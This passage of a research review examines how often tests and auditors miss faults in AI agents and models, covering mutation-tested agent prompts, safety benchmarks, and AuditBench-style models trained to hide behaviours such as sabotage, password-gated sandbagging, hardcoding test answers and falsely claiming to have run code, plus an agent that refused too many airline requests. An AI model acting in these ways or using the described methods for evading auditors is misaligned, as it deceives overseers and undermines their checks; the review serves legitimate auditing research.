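Bhardwaj has not published a mutation score for any suite. His main experiment compared ordinary pass/fail testing with a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers that describe a run, such as which tools the agent used and how long its answer was. The fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time. The pass/fail tests never did, because the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout. The result shows that fingerprints are sensitive to change, but not that they can detect when an agent has become worse.

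### Checking that the alteration worked

Changing an agent's prompt does not always change its behaviour. A model may keep checking customers' identities after someone deletes the instruction to do so, in which case a test suite that reports no change is correct.

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) dealt with this by probing each altered agent before running the suite. Its four agents handled customer support, data analysis, technical incidents and expense claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tests from a specification, then refined each agent's prompt until the agent passed. In a separate session, without access to the tests, Claude wrote faulty versions of the finished prompt. One version let customers skip the identity check and another revealed personal data on request. The tests did not need a judge. For example, a program detected leaks by searching the agent's replies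 for a made-up social security number from the test data.

The probes showed that 87% of the intended alterations took effect. Rehan left out the alterations that had not worked after five attempts. A successful probe serves the same purpose as the triggering input that came with each LAVA bug.

The suites' average mutation scores ranged from 86% to 100%. In one of three runs, the tests for the data agent missed a version that made up figures. In both completed runs, the tests for the incident agent missed a version that skipped looking up the written procedure. The suites for updated specifications caught both faults.

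These scores are probably too high. Each agent had only five to seven intended faults, and Claude wrote the tests from a specification that listed them. One failing test counted as a detection, and Rehan does not report rerunning the suites on the unaltered prompts to see how many tests failed by chance. The first customer-support suites had a median of 47 tests. An unaltered agent that passed each of 47 tests 98% of the time would fail at least one in 61% of runs. Rehan acknowledges that some of the excluded alterations may have been real faults that the suite would have missed.

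### Testing every agent but missing half the safety faults

Developers often judge a suite by its coverage, the share of a system's parts that the tests use at least once. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, examined whether suites also detect faults in the parts they use. They studied ten workflows in which agents pass work to one another.

In one airline workflow, the first agent sends each customer either to an agent that answers questions or to one that books seats. The question-answering agent is not allowed to use the tool that changes seats. One alteration removes this restriction, but customers who ask ordinary questions still get the same answers, so tests made up of such questions will usually pass. A test that asks the question-answering agent to change a seat is much more likely to reveal the fault.

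Kahani and Bagherzadeh made 1,084 altered workflows and ran them with GPT-4.1 mini. They ran each test three times and counted a change only if it appeared in at least two of the runs. This reduces false detections, but a change that appears in one run in ten would be counted on a given test only about 3% of the time.

The table gives miss rates for three suites that imitate common testing habits. The third column covers changes to the set of agents and tools the workflow used. The last column covers alterations that led an agent to use a tool the original workflow had forbidden.

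| Suite | What it tests | Missed, of 983 changes in coordination | Missed, of 177 safety faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick checks | agents within two handovers of the start, and their tools | 28% | 44% |
| Random | 10% of the workflow's parts and connections | 51% | 60% |
| Task success | every agent, with at most one tool each | 44% | 50% |

The task-success suite covers every agent but misses half of the safety faults, so high coverage did not imply a high mutation score, at least when coverage means reaching each agent. A fourth suite, with a test for every agent, permitted tool, handover and ban, was guaranteed a perfect score because the researchers counted only alterations that at least one of its tests could detect. The miss rates in the table are therefore minimums for these workflows.

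The three suites were worst at detecting when someone had deleted a ban on a tool without granting permission to use it, missing 72% to 81% of these cases. This change was less dangerous than it sounds, because in this system the tool stayed unusable and no forbidden action followed. The 177 safety faults came from explicitly permitting a banned tool or redirecting an agent to one.

### Seven realistic defects and one detection

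Developers can also have a language model write a suite from the agent's instructions. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) tested such a suite on an airline's customer-service agent from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The generator extracted 30 requirements from the airline's policy and wrote three scenarios for each: an ordinary request, an unusual case and a difficult but harmless customer. Yadav compared these 90 scenarios with the benchmark's 50 hand-written tasks.

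The seven defects imitate failures that earlier studies found in agent software. Yadav ran each scenario once per version of the agent and fixed the detection rule in advance. A suite detected a defect if the pass rate fell by more than 0.10 and the 95% interval for the fall excluded zero. In the table, a minus sign means the pass rate rose.

| Defect | Fall, 90 generated scenarios | Fall, 50 hand-written tasks |
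|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule on cancelling within 24 hours | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Change "cannot" to "can" in one rule | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Remove the tool that cancels bookings | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Rename an input to one tool | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Always transfer the customer to a human | 0.14 (detected) | −0.02 |
| Keep only the first 40% of the policy | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Keep only the last four turns of the conversation | −0.04 | −0.08 |

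The generated suite detected one of the seven defects and the hand-written suite detected none, so their miss rates were 86% and 100%. Two defects lowered the hand-written suite's score by more than 0.10, but neither counted as a detection because both intervals included zero. The renamed input lowered the generated suite's score by exactly 0.10, which didn't count because the rule required a larger drop. The one detection would not have counted either if the threshold had been 0.15. These rates are very imprecise because there were only seven defects, each tried once.

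The mix of scenarios also affected what a suite detected. A suite of only the 30 ordinary requests detected nothing. Yadav then drew 20 suites of the same size from all three kinds of scenario, and five of them detected the agent that always transferred customers.

### Why the rule could not fire

Suppose a suite has 100 scenarios and a defect affects only eight that passed before. Even if all eight now fail, the pass rate falls by only 8/100 = 0.08. The rule requires a fall of more than 0.10, so this defect alone cannot trigger it, however severe the failures are.

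Yadav calls this limit the ceiling:

ceiling = affected scenarios that passed before / all scenarios in the suite

An evaluator can calculate this ceiling before introducing a defect, using the original agent's results and a list of the scenarios that involve the affected part. Making the suite larger does not raise the ceiling if the mix of scenarios stays the same, because 80 scenarios in 1,000 also give a ceiling of 0.08.

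Yadav could list the affected scenarios for five of the seven defects. On the generated suite, the ceilings were 0 for the deleted rule, 0.02 for the changed word, 0.09 for the missing tool, 0.10 for the constant transfers and 0.49 for the shortened policy. The first four were too low for the detection rule to fire on the listed scenarios alone. The shortened policy could have lowered the score substantially but barely did, so a high ceiling does not guarantee detection.

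Twelve generated scenarios needed the cancellation tool. The agent had passed eight of them with the tool, and it failed all eight without it. It also failed three hand-written tasks that needed the tool and that it had previously passed, but the total score rose from 25 to 27 of 50 because of chance improvements on other tasks. A developer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the agent was slightly better without the tool.

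Scoring only the affected scenarios makes this defect obvious. The pass rate fell by 0.67 on the 12 generated scenarios and by 0.43 on the seven hand-written tasks that needed the tool. The second figure is partly due to luck. When Yadav ran those seven tasks three more times each, the original agent passed three of 21 runs and the altered one passed none, a fall of 0.14. Scoring affected scenarios separately can also reveal that a supposed defect helped. Removing the cancellation rule improved the agent's results on the 13 hand-written tasks that involved the rule, because the agent had been refusing too many requests with it in place.

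The ceiling limits only the effect on scenarios that the evaluator has listed. In a second experiment, on a retailer's agent, the evaluator listed no hand-written tasks for the constant-transfer defect, so its ceiling was zero. The rule still fired, with a fall of 0.17, because the defect affected other conversations. Random variation can also push a fall past the ceiling. Running the whole suite twice on the unaltered agent would show how often the rule fires by chance, but the study does not report doing this.

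How a suite checked results also affected what it could detect. For the airline agent that always transferred customers, programs that checked the final state of the bookings recorded a fall of only 0.07, while a model that read the conversations recorded a fall of 0.22. In some tasks the correct outcome is an unchanged booking, so an agent that transfers every customer can pass the final-state check without doing its job.

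These seven defects mostly damage service, but the same arithmetic applies to any safety suite that reports an average score. If eight of its 100 scenarios test whether the agent asks before sending money, an agent that stops asking can lower the score by at most 0.08. Reporting a separate score for each kind of danger avoids this dilution, but each kind then needs enough runs to distinguish a real drop from chance.

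A useless system can outscore some real models on a safety benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether recorded agent runs were safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get an F1 score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

### Scenarios that should expose a fault but do not

A test suite can include a scenario about a danger and still fail to trigger the unsafe behavior. *REGATTA* (Luong and Sanyal, 2026) measured this gap by planting 25 faults in the prompts of finance, insurance and healthcare agents. One fault raised the threshold for reporting a cash transaction from $10,000 to $15,000. Three models wrote 180 suites of 30 scenarios each. A judge model read the scenarios and decided which faults they should expose, then read the faulty agents' replies and decided which faults had appeared.

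The gap was largest for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. On paper, suites written by Claude Sonnet 4 should have exposed 67% of these, but they exposed only 20% when run. For the other two generators, the figures fell from 30% to 17% and from 70% to 28%. But the suites exposed 95% to 98% of faults in which the agent lacked a required rule, because almost any relevant question revealed them.

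A lenient judge may explain part of the gap. A finance expert reviewed 50 of the judgments made on paper and disagreed with seven. In all seven, the judge had said that a scenario would expose the fault. The rates from the actual runs are uncertain too. Each agent had five faults at once, and Luong and Sanyal did not run an unaltered agent for comparison, so some apparent detections may have been ordinary mistakes. In seven of the 25 faults, the rule the agent was supposed to break is also misstated.

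### Looking for dangers outside the benchmark

All of these experiments use faults that an evaluator chose. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to find dangers that existing benchmarks leave out. Their method, SafeAudit, works in four steps:

1. A language model turns each case in a benchmark into a safety rule that begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". The researchers reduce these to between seven and 20 rules for each environment, such as email or travel.
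2. A model works out sequences of tool calls that could go wrong, then writes 500 new scenarios based on them.
3. The agent attempts the scenarios while the researchers add the rules to its instructions one at a time. After each addition, they remove every scenario that a judge model now considers safe.
4. The share of the 500 scenarios still judged unsafe at the end is the uncovered rate.

In one example, a user asks an email agent to forward financial results to "the billing head". The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the confidential file to the contractor because that name comes first.

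The main experiment used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, with four environments from each of three benchmarks. The table shows the uncovered rate for each benchmark, averaged over its four environments.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

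Chen and colleagues say that more than 20% of unsafe behaviour was left uncovered across the three benchmarks and 12 environments. That is true of the overall average (31%), but individual results ranged from 5.6% to 78%, and every result for AgentHarm was below 20%.

They also tested five stronger models on five environments from Agent-SafetyBench. GPT-5 had the lowest uncovered rates, from 6.6% to 13.4%, and Qwen3-32B the highest, from 27.8% to 46.4%. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 mostly fell in between. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

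The uncovered rate differs from the benchmark's miss rate because its denominator is a set of scenarios that another model wrote, and nobody knows how well they represent the dangers an agent would meet in use. That model also had instructions to discard ideas that simple rules would block, which raises the rate. For GPT-4o mini in the health environment of the same benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, the uncovered rate was 70% with SafeAudit's scenarios but 20% with scenarios that a model wrote from a simpler prompt.

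The rate also depends on the agent. In the email environment, it was 9.8% for GPT-5 and 45% for Qwen3-32B. If an agent ignores a rule that covers the danger, the scenario still counts as uncovered, even though the benchmark tested for that danger.

The judge that decides which scenarios are unsafe is also a model, and such judges make mistakes, as they do in red-team tools. When Chen and colleagues replaced their judge with GPT-4.1, the uncovered rate fell from 56% to 46% for email and rose from 38% to 44% for a banking environment.

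Random behaviour lowers the rate. A scenario leaves the pool after a single safe result, even if the new rule had nothing to do with that result. The email environment had 12 rules for GPT-4o mini. If the agent behaved unsafely in 90% of attempts regardless of its instructions, only 28% of such scenarios would remain after 12 rounds, and the benchmark would seem to cover the other 72%.

SafeAudit is therefore more useful for finding examples of dangers a benchmark misses than for measuring how many it misses. Each remaining scenario could become a new test once a person confirms that the agent's action was harmful.

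## How often do auditors find bad behaviour planted in a model?

Researchers measure how often an auditor misses hidden behaviour by testing it on models they have trained to misbehave. They call these "model organisms", after the animals biologists breed for experiments.

In 2025, Anthropic held a blind auditing game. Its researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams investigated the model and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. This miss rate of one in four comes from only one model with one planted objective.

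People who have learned which behaviour was planted in a model cannot repeat the audit, so Anthropic built AI agents that can. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that read its internal activity. In one run, the agent used those tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model recommended packing bottled water.

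The investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, a miss rate of 87%, and often fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the miss rate fell to 58%. Four runs would have been enough to reach 58% if they had failed independently and no correct finding had been lost. Many of the agents therefore probably made the same mistakes, or the combining step dropped some of their correct findings. Both miss rates may be too low, because Anthropic had developed the agent on this game.

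A second agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten behaviours planted in other test models, a miss rate of 30%. A person still had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### How to plant a behaviour

AuditBench has 56 models, all made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways:

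- Conversations: the model trained on 6,000 example chats. In half of them the assistant displayed the behaviour, and the rest were ordinary chats that taught it to act normally elsewhere.
- Documents: the model trained on 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore had another model try to extract confessions through direct questions, role play and writing the start of the target's reply. Whenever this worked, a third model rewrote the answer to remove the admission. The researchers trained half of the AuditBench models only to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with KTO, which also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and these models confessed less often. Each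 behaviour has four versions, one for each combination of the two ways of planting it and the two ways of training against confession.

Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each behaviour had taken hold by testing the model in 50 scenarios designed to bring it out and having a judge model score the replies. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than unaltered Llama did. Without this check, an apparent miss might only mean that the behaviour wasn't there.

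In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter check on smaller versions of these models, made from Qwen3-14B. They set criteria in advance for how clearly a model had to differ from unaltered Qwen, and only seven of 13 models passed. The main AuditBench results do not use the Qwen models, but anyone who measures an auditor on the Qwen models may be counting some correct verdicts as misses.

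Planting can also leave traces, as it did in LAVA's software bugs. The first KTO-trained models often wrote the user's next message after their own reply. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to faulty training data, in which 11.2% of examples had a user's message where the assistant's should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the share of replies with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

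### Results with 13 sets of tools

The auditor in AuditBench is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Its instructions state that PRISM-4 has a planted behaviour but not what it is. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent narrows its findings to at most ten descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the agent with ordinary chat alone and with each of 12 additional tools. They ran it 16 times per model in each configuration, or 896 times per row of this table.

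| Tool added to ordinary chat | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% | 77.7% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Starting the model's replies, in batches | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Having the model continue raw text, in batches | 58.0% | 42.0% |

The best tool gives the model the start of a text, such as "INTERNAL MEMO:", without chat formatting, and the model continues it. A helper model writes 20 or 100 of these openings at a time and returns all the results to the agent.

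Petri is an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. One model simulates a situation and plays everyone in it except the target, and a judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In AuditBench, the agent received summaries of the 50 most suspicious Petri transcripts for each model, so the 69.1% miss rate applies to that agent, not to Petri. Sheshadri and colleagues used the first version of Petri with its default instructions, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage and have little to do with the planted behaviours.

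The results behind these averages vary widely by behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the habit of agreeing in 41. Using both chat and summaries would probably catch more than either alone.

How the researchers planted a behaviour affected the miss rate even more. On document-trained models, having the model continue raw text had a miss rate of 13.4% with the weaker training against confession and 17.4% with KTO. Its average across all models was 42.0%, so its miss rate on conversation-trained models must have been about 69%. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

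One likely reason is that a document-trained model has read descriptions of its own behaviour and can repeat them. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that 15.2% of 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions named PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, even though the prompts didn't mention PRISM-4. Given the prompt "Imagine a world", a model trained to sabotage reward functions continued with a passage about the opaque answers of "AI systems like PRISM-4". In a sample of 300 leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as fact. A tool that asks for raw text is well suited to finding such leaks, so its 58.0% success rate partly reflects how the researchers planted the behaviours.

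### Evidence that the agent did not use

Several tools produced good evidence that the agent then wasted. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their transcripts suggest three causes.

When the tool required the agent to write its own openings for the model to continue, the agent wrote none in two thirds of runs. It succeeded in only about 15% of runs on document-trained behaviours that the batch version found reliably.

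Other tools distracted the auditing agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering the target towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent followed those false leads.

The hardest step was getting from a clue to the right explanation. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. A tool that labels patterns in a model's internal activity pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. Another model became more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents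 misread it as flattery.

For some behaviours, the agent only needed the right clue. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, eight with the activity labels, which mentioned AI governance, and 15 with batches of raw text. A miss rate in AuditBench therefore describes a tool and an agent together, and a better agent could lower it without any change to the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026.

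### Ten guesses and no unaltered models

A run counts as a success if any of up to ten descriptions matches the planted behaviour, and wrong descriptions carry no penalty. The judge rejects vague descriptions, but an agent can still gain by listing common faults. Three of the 14 behaviours are flattery, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment. An auditor that submitted those three for every model, without asking any questions, would be right about 12 of the 56 models, or 21%, if the judge accepted the wording. The agent scored 35.5% using ordinary chat, and these three were among the behaviours it found most reliably. It also found less obvious behaviours, such as concern for animal welfare, so it was not merely guessing, but the score from a fixed list of guesses would be a useful baseline.

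*Distill to Detect* (2026) uses a stricter rule for a different set of models. An auditor succeeds only if its final report names the exact hidden preference, such as "preference for owls".

AuditBench also has no unaltered model among its targets, so it can't measure false alarms. The agent knows that something is hidden and isn't given the option of concluding that a model is normal. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 that option. They showed it a few answers that a model had given to questions about itself, and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour or say that there was none. When the answers came from unaltered Llama, Claude correctly said that nothing was hidden in only 8%, 49% or 53% of attempts, depending on the prompt that Llama had received.

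One difficulty is that a normal model may falsely confess to a hidden goal under pressure. When Prasanna and colleagues pressed unaltered Llama to name its goal, a judge counted 9% of its answers as confessions to seeking emotional attachment and 6.5% as confessions to self-promotion.

Two other games included harmless models from the start. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained two models to deliberately do badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three harmless models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours investigating all five without training them further. It missed one of the two underperforming models and flagged all three harmless ones, so it classified only one of the five correctly, compared with one of two if only the underperforming models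 had counted. When it was later allowed to train the models, it caught the one it had missed but still got only two of the five right.

Auditors did better in the other game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for these and two harmless versions. A researcher with two hours to review the results identified all five models correctly.

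Petri's summary reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, so the automated part of the audit had a miss rate of two thirds. Petri had found clear evidence against the other two and almost always recorded it in its notes on individual transcripts, but the evidence was lost when it combined thousands of these notes. The harmless versions also misbehaved occasionally, which obscured the difference in average scores. All three saboteurs scored clearly worse than the ordinary public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but so did the two harmless versions. A threshold low enough to catch every saboteur by average score might therefore have raised two false alarms.

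### Newer auditors

The lowest miss rate reported for AuditBench comes from a tool that looks for leaked training text. It has the model complete many fragments, then ranks the completions by how much more likely they are under this model than under a trusted one. In a reply to Arcadia Alignment, the tool's developers reported that an agent using it found 73% of the planted behaviours, and nearly all of those in document-trained models. If the 73% average weights both kinds of model equally, the agent missed about half of the behaviours in conversation-trained models. The developers warn that models that learn to deceive on their own would not leak text this way, so the tool's success on AuditBench could be misleading.

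Prasanna and colleagues made hidden behaviour easier to detect by training an unaltered Llama on a secretive model's answers to everyday questions. The resulting copy learned about the hidden behaviour faster than it learned to conceal it. Under the most direct prompt, the secretive models disclosed the behaviour in 22% of answers and the copies in 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading three answers at a time, failed to name even the topic of the behaviour in 62% of attempts with the original models and 22% with the copies. The benefit was much smaller for models trained with KTO, and the experiment did not include conversation-trained models.

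Work on Petri has mostly aimed to make its simulated situations more realistic, since a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to stop models recognising tests. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, with the release of version 3.0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

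Researchers use a "realism win rate" to measure how hard it is to tell an audit from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) raised it from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments, but the target models' cheating rate did not change significantly. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the auditor drafted, criticised and revised each of its messages, which raised the win rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 10% to 26%. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), each audit starts from a transcript of a real coding session, so the auditor has less to invent.

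None of these figures is a miss rate. A limited search found no test of Petri 2.0 or 3.0 on the AuditBench models, so it is unclear whether more realistic audits find more of the planted behaviour.

### Does planted misbehaviour resemble the natural kind?

Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that planted behaviours may not represent those in real models. Sheshadri and colleagues say this also applies to AuditBench, and suggest that a behaviour produced by narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually.

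Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this concern in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. They tried to detect the quirks with tools that read a model's internal activity, including an "activation oracle", a language model trained to describe that activity in words.

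| How the model acquired the quirk | Missed by the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods, average | 59% |
| Quirk mixed into the model's normal training | 89% |
| Model trained on the answers of another model with the quirk | 84% |

Mixing the quirk into normal training, the method closest to how a fault might arise by accident, usually made the quirk harder to detect. Adding unrelated training data made some quirks harder for the oracle to find and others easier, and the ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to the next. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that a tool's score on models made by a single method is weak evidence of how it would do on models made by other methods. Their models had only about a billion parameters, though, and the experiment did not test auditors that question a model at length.

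Arcadia Alignment adds that planting a behaviour can damage a model in unrelated ways. Most of the models it tested followed instructions less well than the originals and expressed less consistent preferences. In one Qwen model from AuditBench, the share of replies with properly formed reasoning fell from 100% to 56%. Sheshadri replied that the team had trained these models without reasoning, which probably explains the fall, and had barely used them. Three retrained Llama models kept 95.4% of their original performance on instruction-following tests. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, but agreed that the planted behaviours were more conspicuous than they should be for testing auditors.

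Another defence of planted models is that they do not need to be realistic. *three types of model organism* describes AuditBench as a collection of worst cases, so an auditor that succeeds on them should also succeed on a model that went wrong by accident. This argument works only if planted behaviours are harder to find than accidental ones. That is plausible for the models trained with KTO on conversations, on which nearly every tool failed, but doubtful for document-trained models that recite their own secrets.

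Natural misbehaviour could also be easier to find in some respects. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that underperforms for its own reasons might reveal them in its written reasoning, while a model trained directly to underperform has no such reasons to reveal. Auditors have found natural misbehaviour. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) used an auditor built on Petri to look for the misbehaviour seen in a real incident, and the auditor brought out all four steps in another model, GLM 5.2. But it had a description of each step, and some steps took far more attempts than others.

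Kane and colleagues tested one method on both planted and natural faults. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected fault but update only a small part of its weights. A model that already has the fault should learn to display it openly sooner than one that does not. For five planted behaviours, the method distinguished the altered models from harmless controls, which ten prompting attacks could not do. It also worked on a natural fault in Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the adjustable weights updated, the model displayed this fault at 64% of the level that full training produced. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had failed to provoke in the model.

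This is some evidence that a method developed on planted behaviours can also work on natural ones. But the auditor has to suspect the right fault before training on it, and the researchers could test the method on natural faults only because somebody had already found them.

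## Can missed faults be estimated without a list of them?

So far, every miss rate has depended on a list of faults that were planted or already found. Ecologists face a similar problem without such a list. They cannot catch every beetle in a forest, so they use the species they caught to estimate how many they missed. Software engineers have borrowed these methods and added one of their own, which uses planted faults to estimate the number of natural ones.

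### Error seeding

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed error seeding in the early 1970s. Testers plant S faults in a program, and a tool finds s of them along with n natural faults. If the tool finds the same share of both kinds, then:

estimated natural faults = n × S / s

*Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) gives an example in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 natural ones. The estimated total is 219 / 0.73 = 300 natural faults, which leaves 81 undetected.

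*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumptions behind the formula on 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions of these programs, each with one planted error. Some planted errors and some natural errors were very hard to find, which they took as support for the method. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one.

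Yang and colleagues' test of skill scanners allows a more direct check, because their corpus contained 643 planted malicious skills and 243 natural ones. The rules in Cisco's skill-scanner caught 283 of the planted skills and 37 of the natural ones, so error seeding would give an estimate of 37 × 643 / 283 = 84 natural skills, about a third of the actual number. The rules in NVIDIA's skillspector caught a larger share of the natural skills than of the planted ones, and the same calculation gives about 320, a third too many. Someone with only one of these scanners could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

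The formula fails completely if a tool finds no natural faults. In Bundt and colleagues' experiments, fuzzers found most of the planted bugs but none of the 50 natural ones, so the formula would have estimated zero natural bugs. The test setup partly caused this result, but a tester without a list of the natural bugs would not have known that.

*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls the method's assumptions "troubling" and warns against placing much confidence in the result. But it says such an estimate is better than a guess, and recommends comparing several estimates made in different ways.

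### Capture and recapture

A biologist can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

The same reasoning works with two tools. Suppose the first finds a faults, the second finds b, and m of these are the same. The second tool found a share m/a of the first tool's faults. If it also found that share of all N faults, then b/N = m/a, so:

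N = ab / m

If two tools find 60 and 50 faults with 30 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together they found 80, so there are about 20 faults that neither tool found.

The formula requires the tools' successes to be independent. If some faults are easy for both tools and others are hard for both, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. If the tools specialise in different faults, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

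The formula can be tested against a known total using LAVA-M, the set of four programs with planted bugs. The estimates in the table were calculated for this reference from the counts that Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published.

| Programs | Fuzzer | Symbolic execution | Both | Estimated total | Bugs planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 16 | 27 | 2 | 216 | 2,265 |
| All except `who` | 16 | 9 | 2 | 72 | 129 |
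| `base64` only | 7 | 9 | 2 | 32 | 44 |

For the whole set, the formula's estimate is less than a tenth of the actual number of bugs. Most of the bugs missing from the estimate are in `who`, where the two tools found only 18. Neither tool could practically reach most of the other 2,118 in the five hours allowed. A bug that neither tool can reach adds nothing to a, b or m, so it cannot affect the estimate.

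The effect of reach can be calculated. Suppose the first tool can reach R₁ faults, the second can reach R₂, and R₁₂ of these are within reach of both. If each tool finds a random share of the faults it can reach, the formula gives roughly:

R₁ × R₂ / R₁₂

This expression does not include the true total. If a program has 1,000 faults and both tools can reach only the same 200, the estimate is 200. If each tool can reach 500 of the faults but only 100 of those are the same, the estimate is 2,500.

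The result for `base64` is much closer, but it is based on only two shared bugs. With one shared bug the estimate would have been 63, and with three it would have been 21. The symbolic execution tool found nothing in `uniq` and `md5sum`, so the formula gives no estimate for them.

*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found a similar problem with human reviewers when it compared several versions of the method using data from real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. An evaluator with two tools has even fewer sets of findings to compare than one with three inspectors.

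### Malicious skills that two methods missed

Capture-recapture can at least give a rough correction when a study counted only the faults its own methods found. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 131 malicious skills on public hubs. Their five-passage method found 109 of them, and the same language model found 81 when it read each skill in full. The published breakdown shows that 50 skills were found only by the first method, 22 only by the second and 59 by both.

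The estimates below are also this reference's arithmetic.

| Skills | Five passages | Full text | Both | Found by either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 41 | 44 | 36 | 49 | 50 |
| Disguised | 68 | 37 | 23 | 82 | 109 |
| All, calculated together | 109 | 81 | 59 | 131 | 150 |

Pooling overt and disguised skills gives an estimate of about 150 malicious skills, including 19 that both methods missed. Estimating the two groups separately and adding the results gives about 160. The second estimate is probably better, because disguised skills seem to be harder for both methods to detect, and mixing them with overt ones makes the overlap look too large.

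Nearly all of the estimated missing skills are disguised. If there are 109 disguised skills, the five-passage method missed 38% of them instead of the published 17%, and the full-text method missed 66% instead of 55%.

Even these figures may be too low. Both methods use DeepSeek-V4 as the judge, so both will probably miss a malicious skill that this model classifies as harmless. In the laboratory test, most of the five-passage method's misses happened because the judge cleared a passage that contained the attack. The estimate also leaves out 121 flagged skills that the reviewers could not classify, and it could rise or fall if some of those were malicious.

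### Why agreement between scanners is not enough

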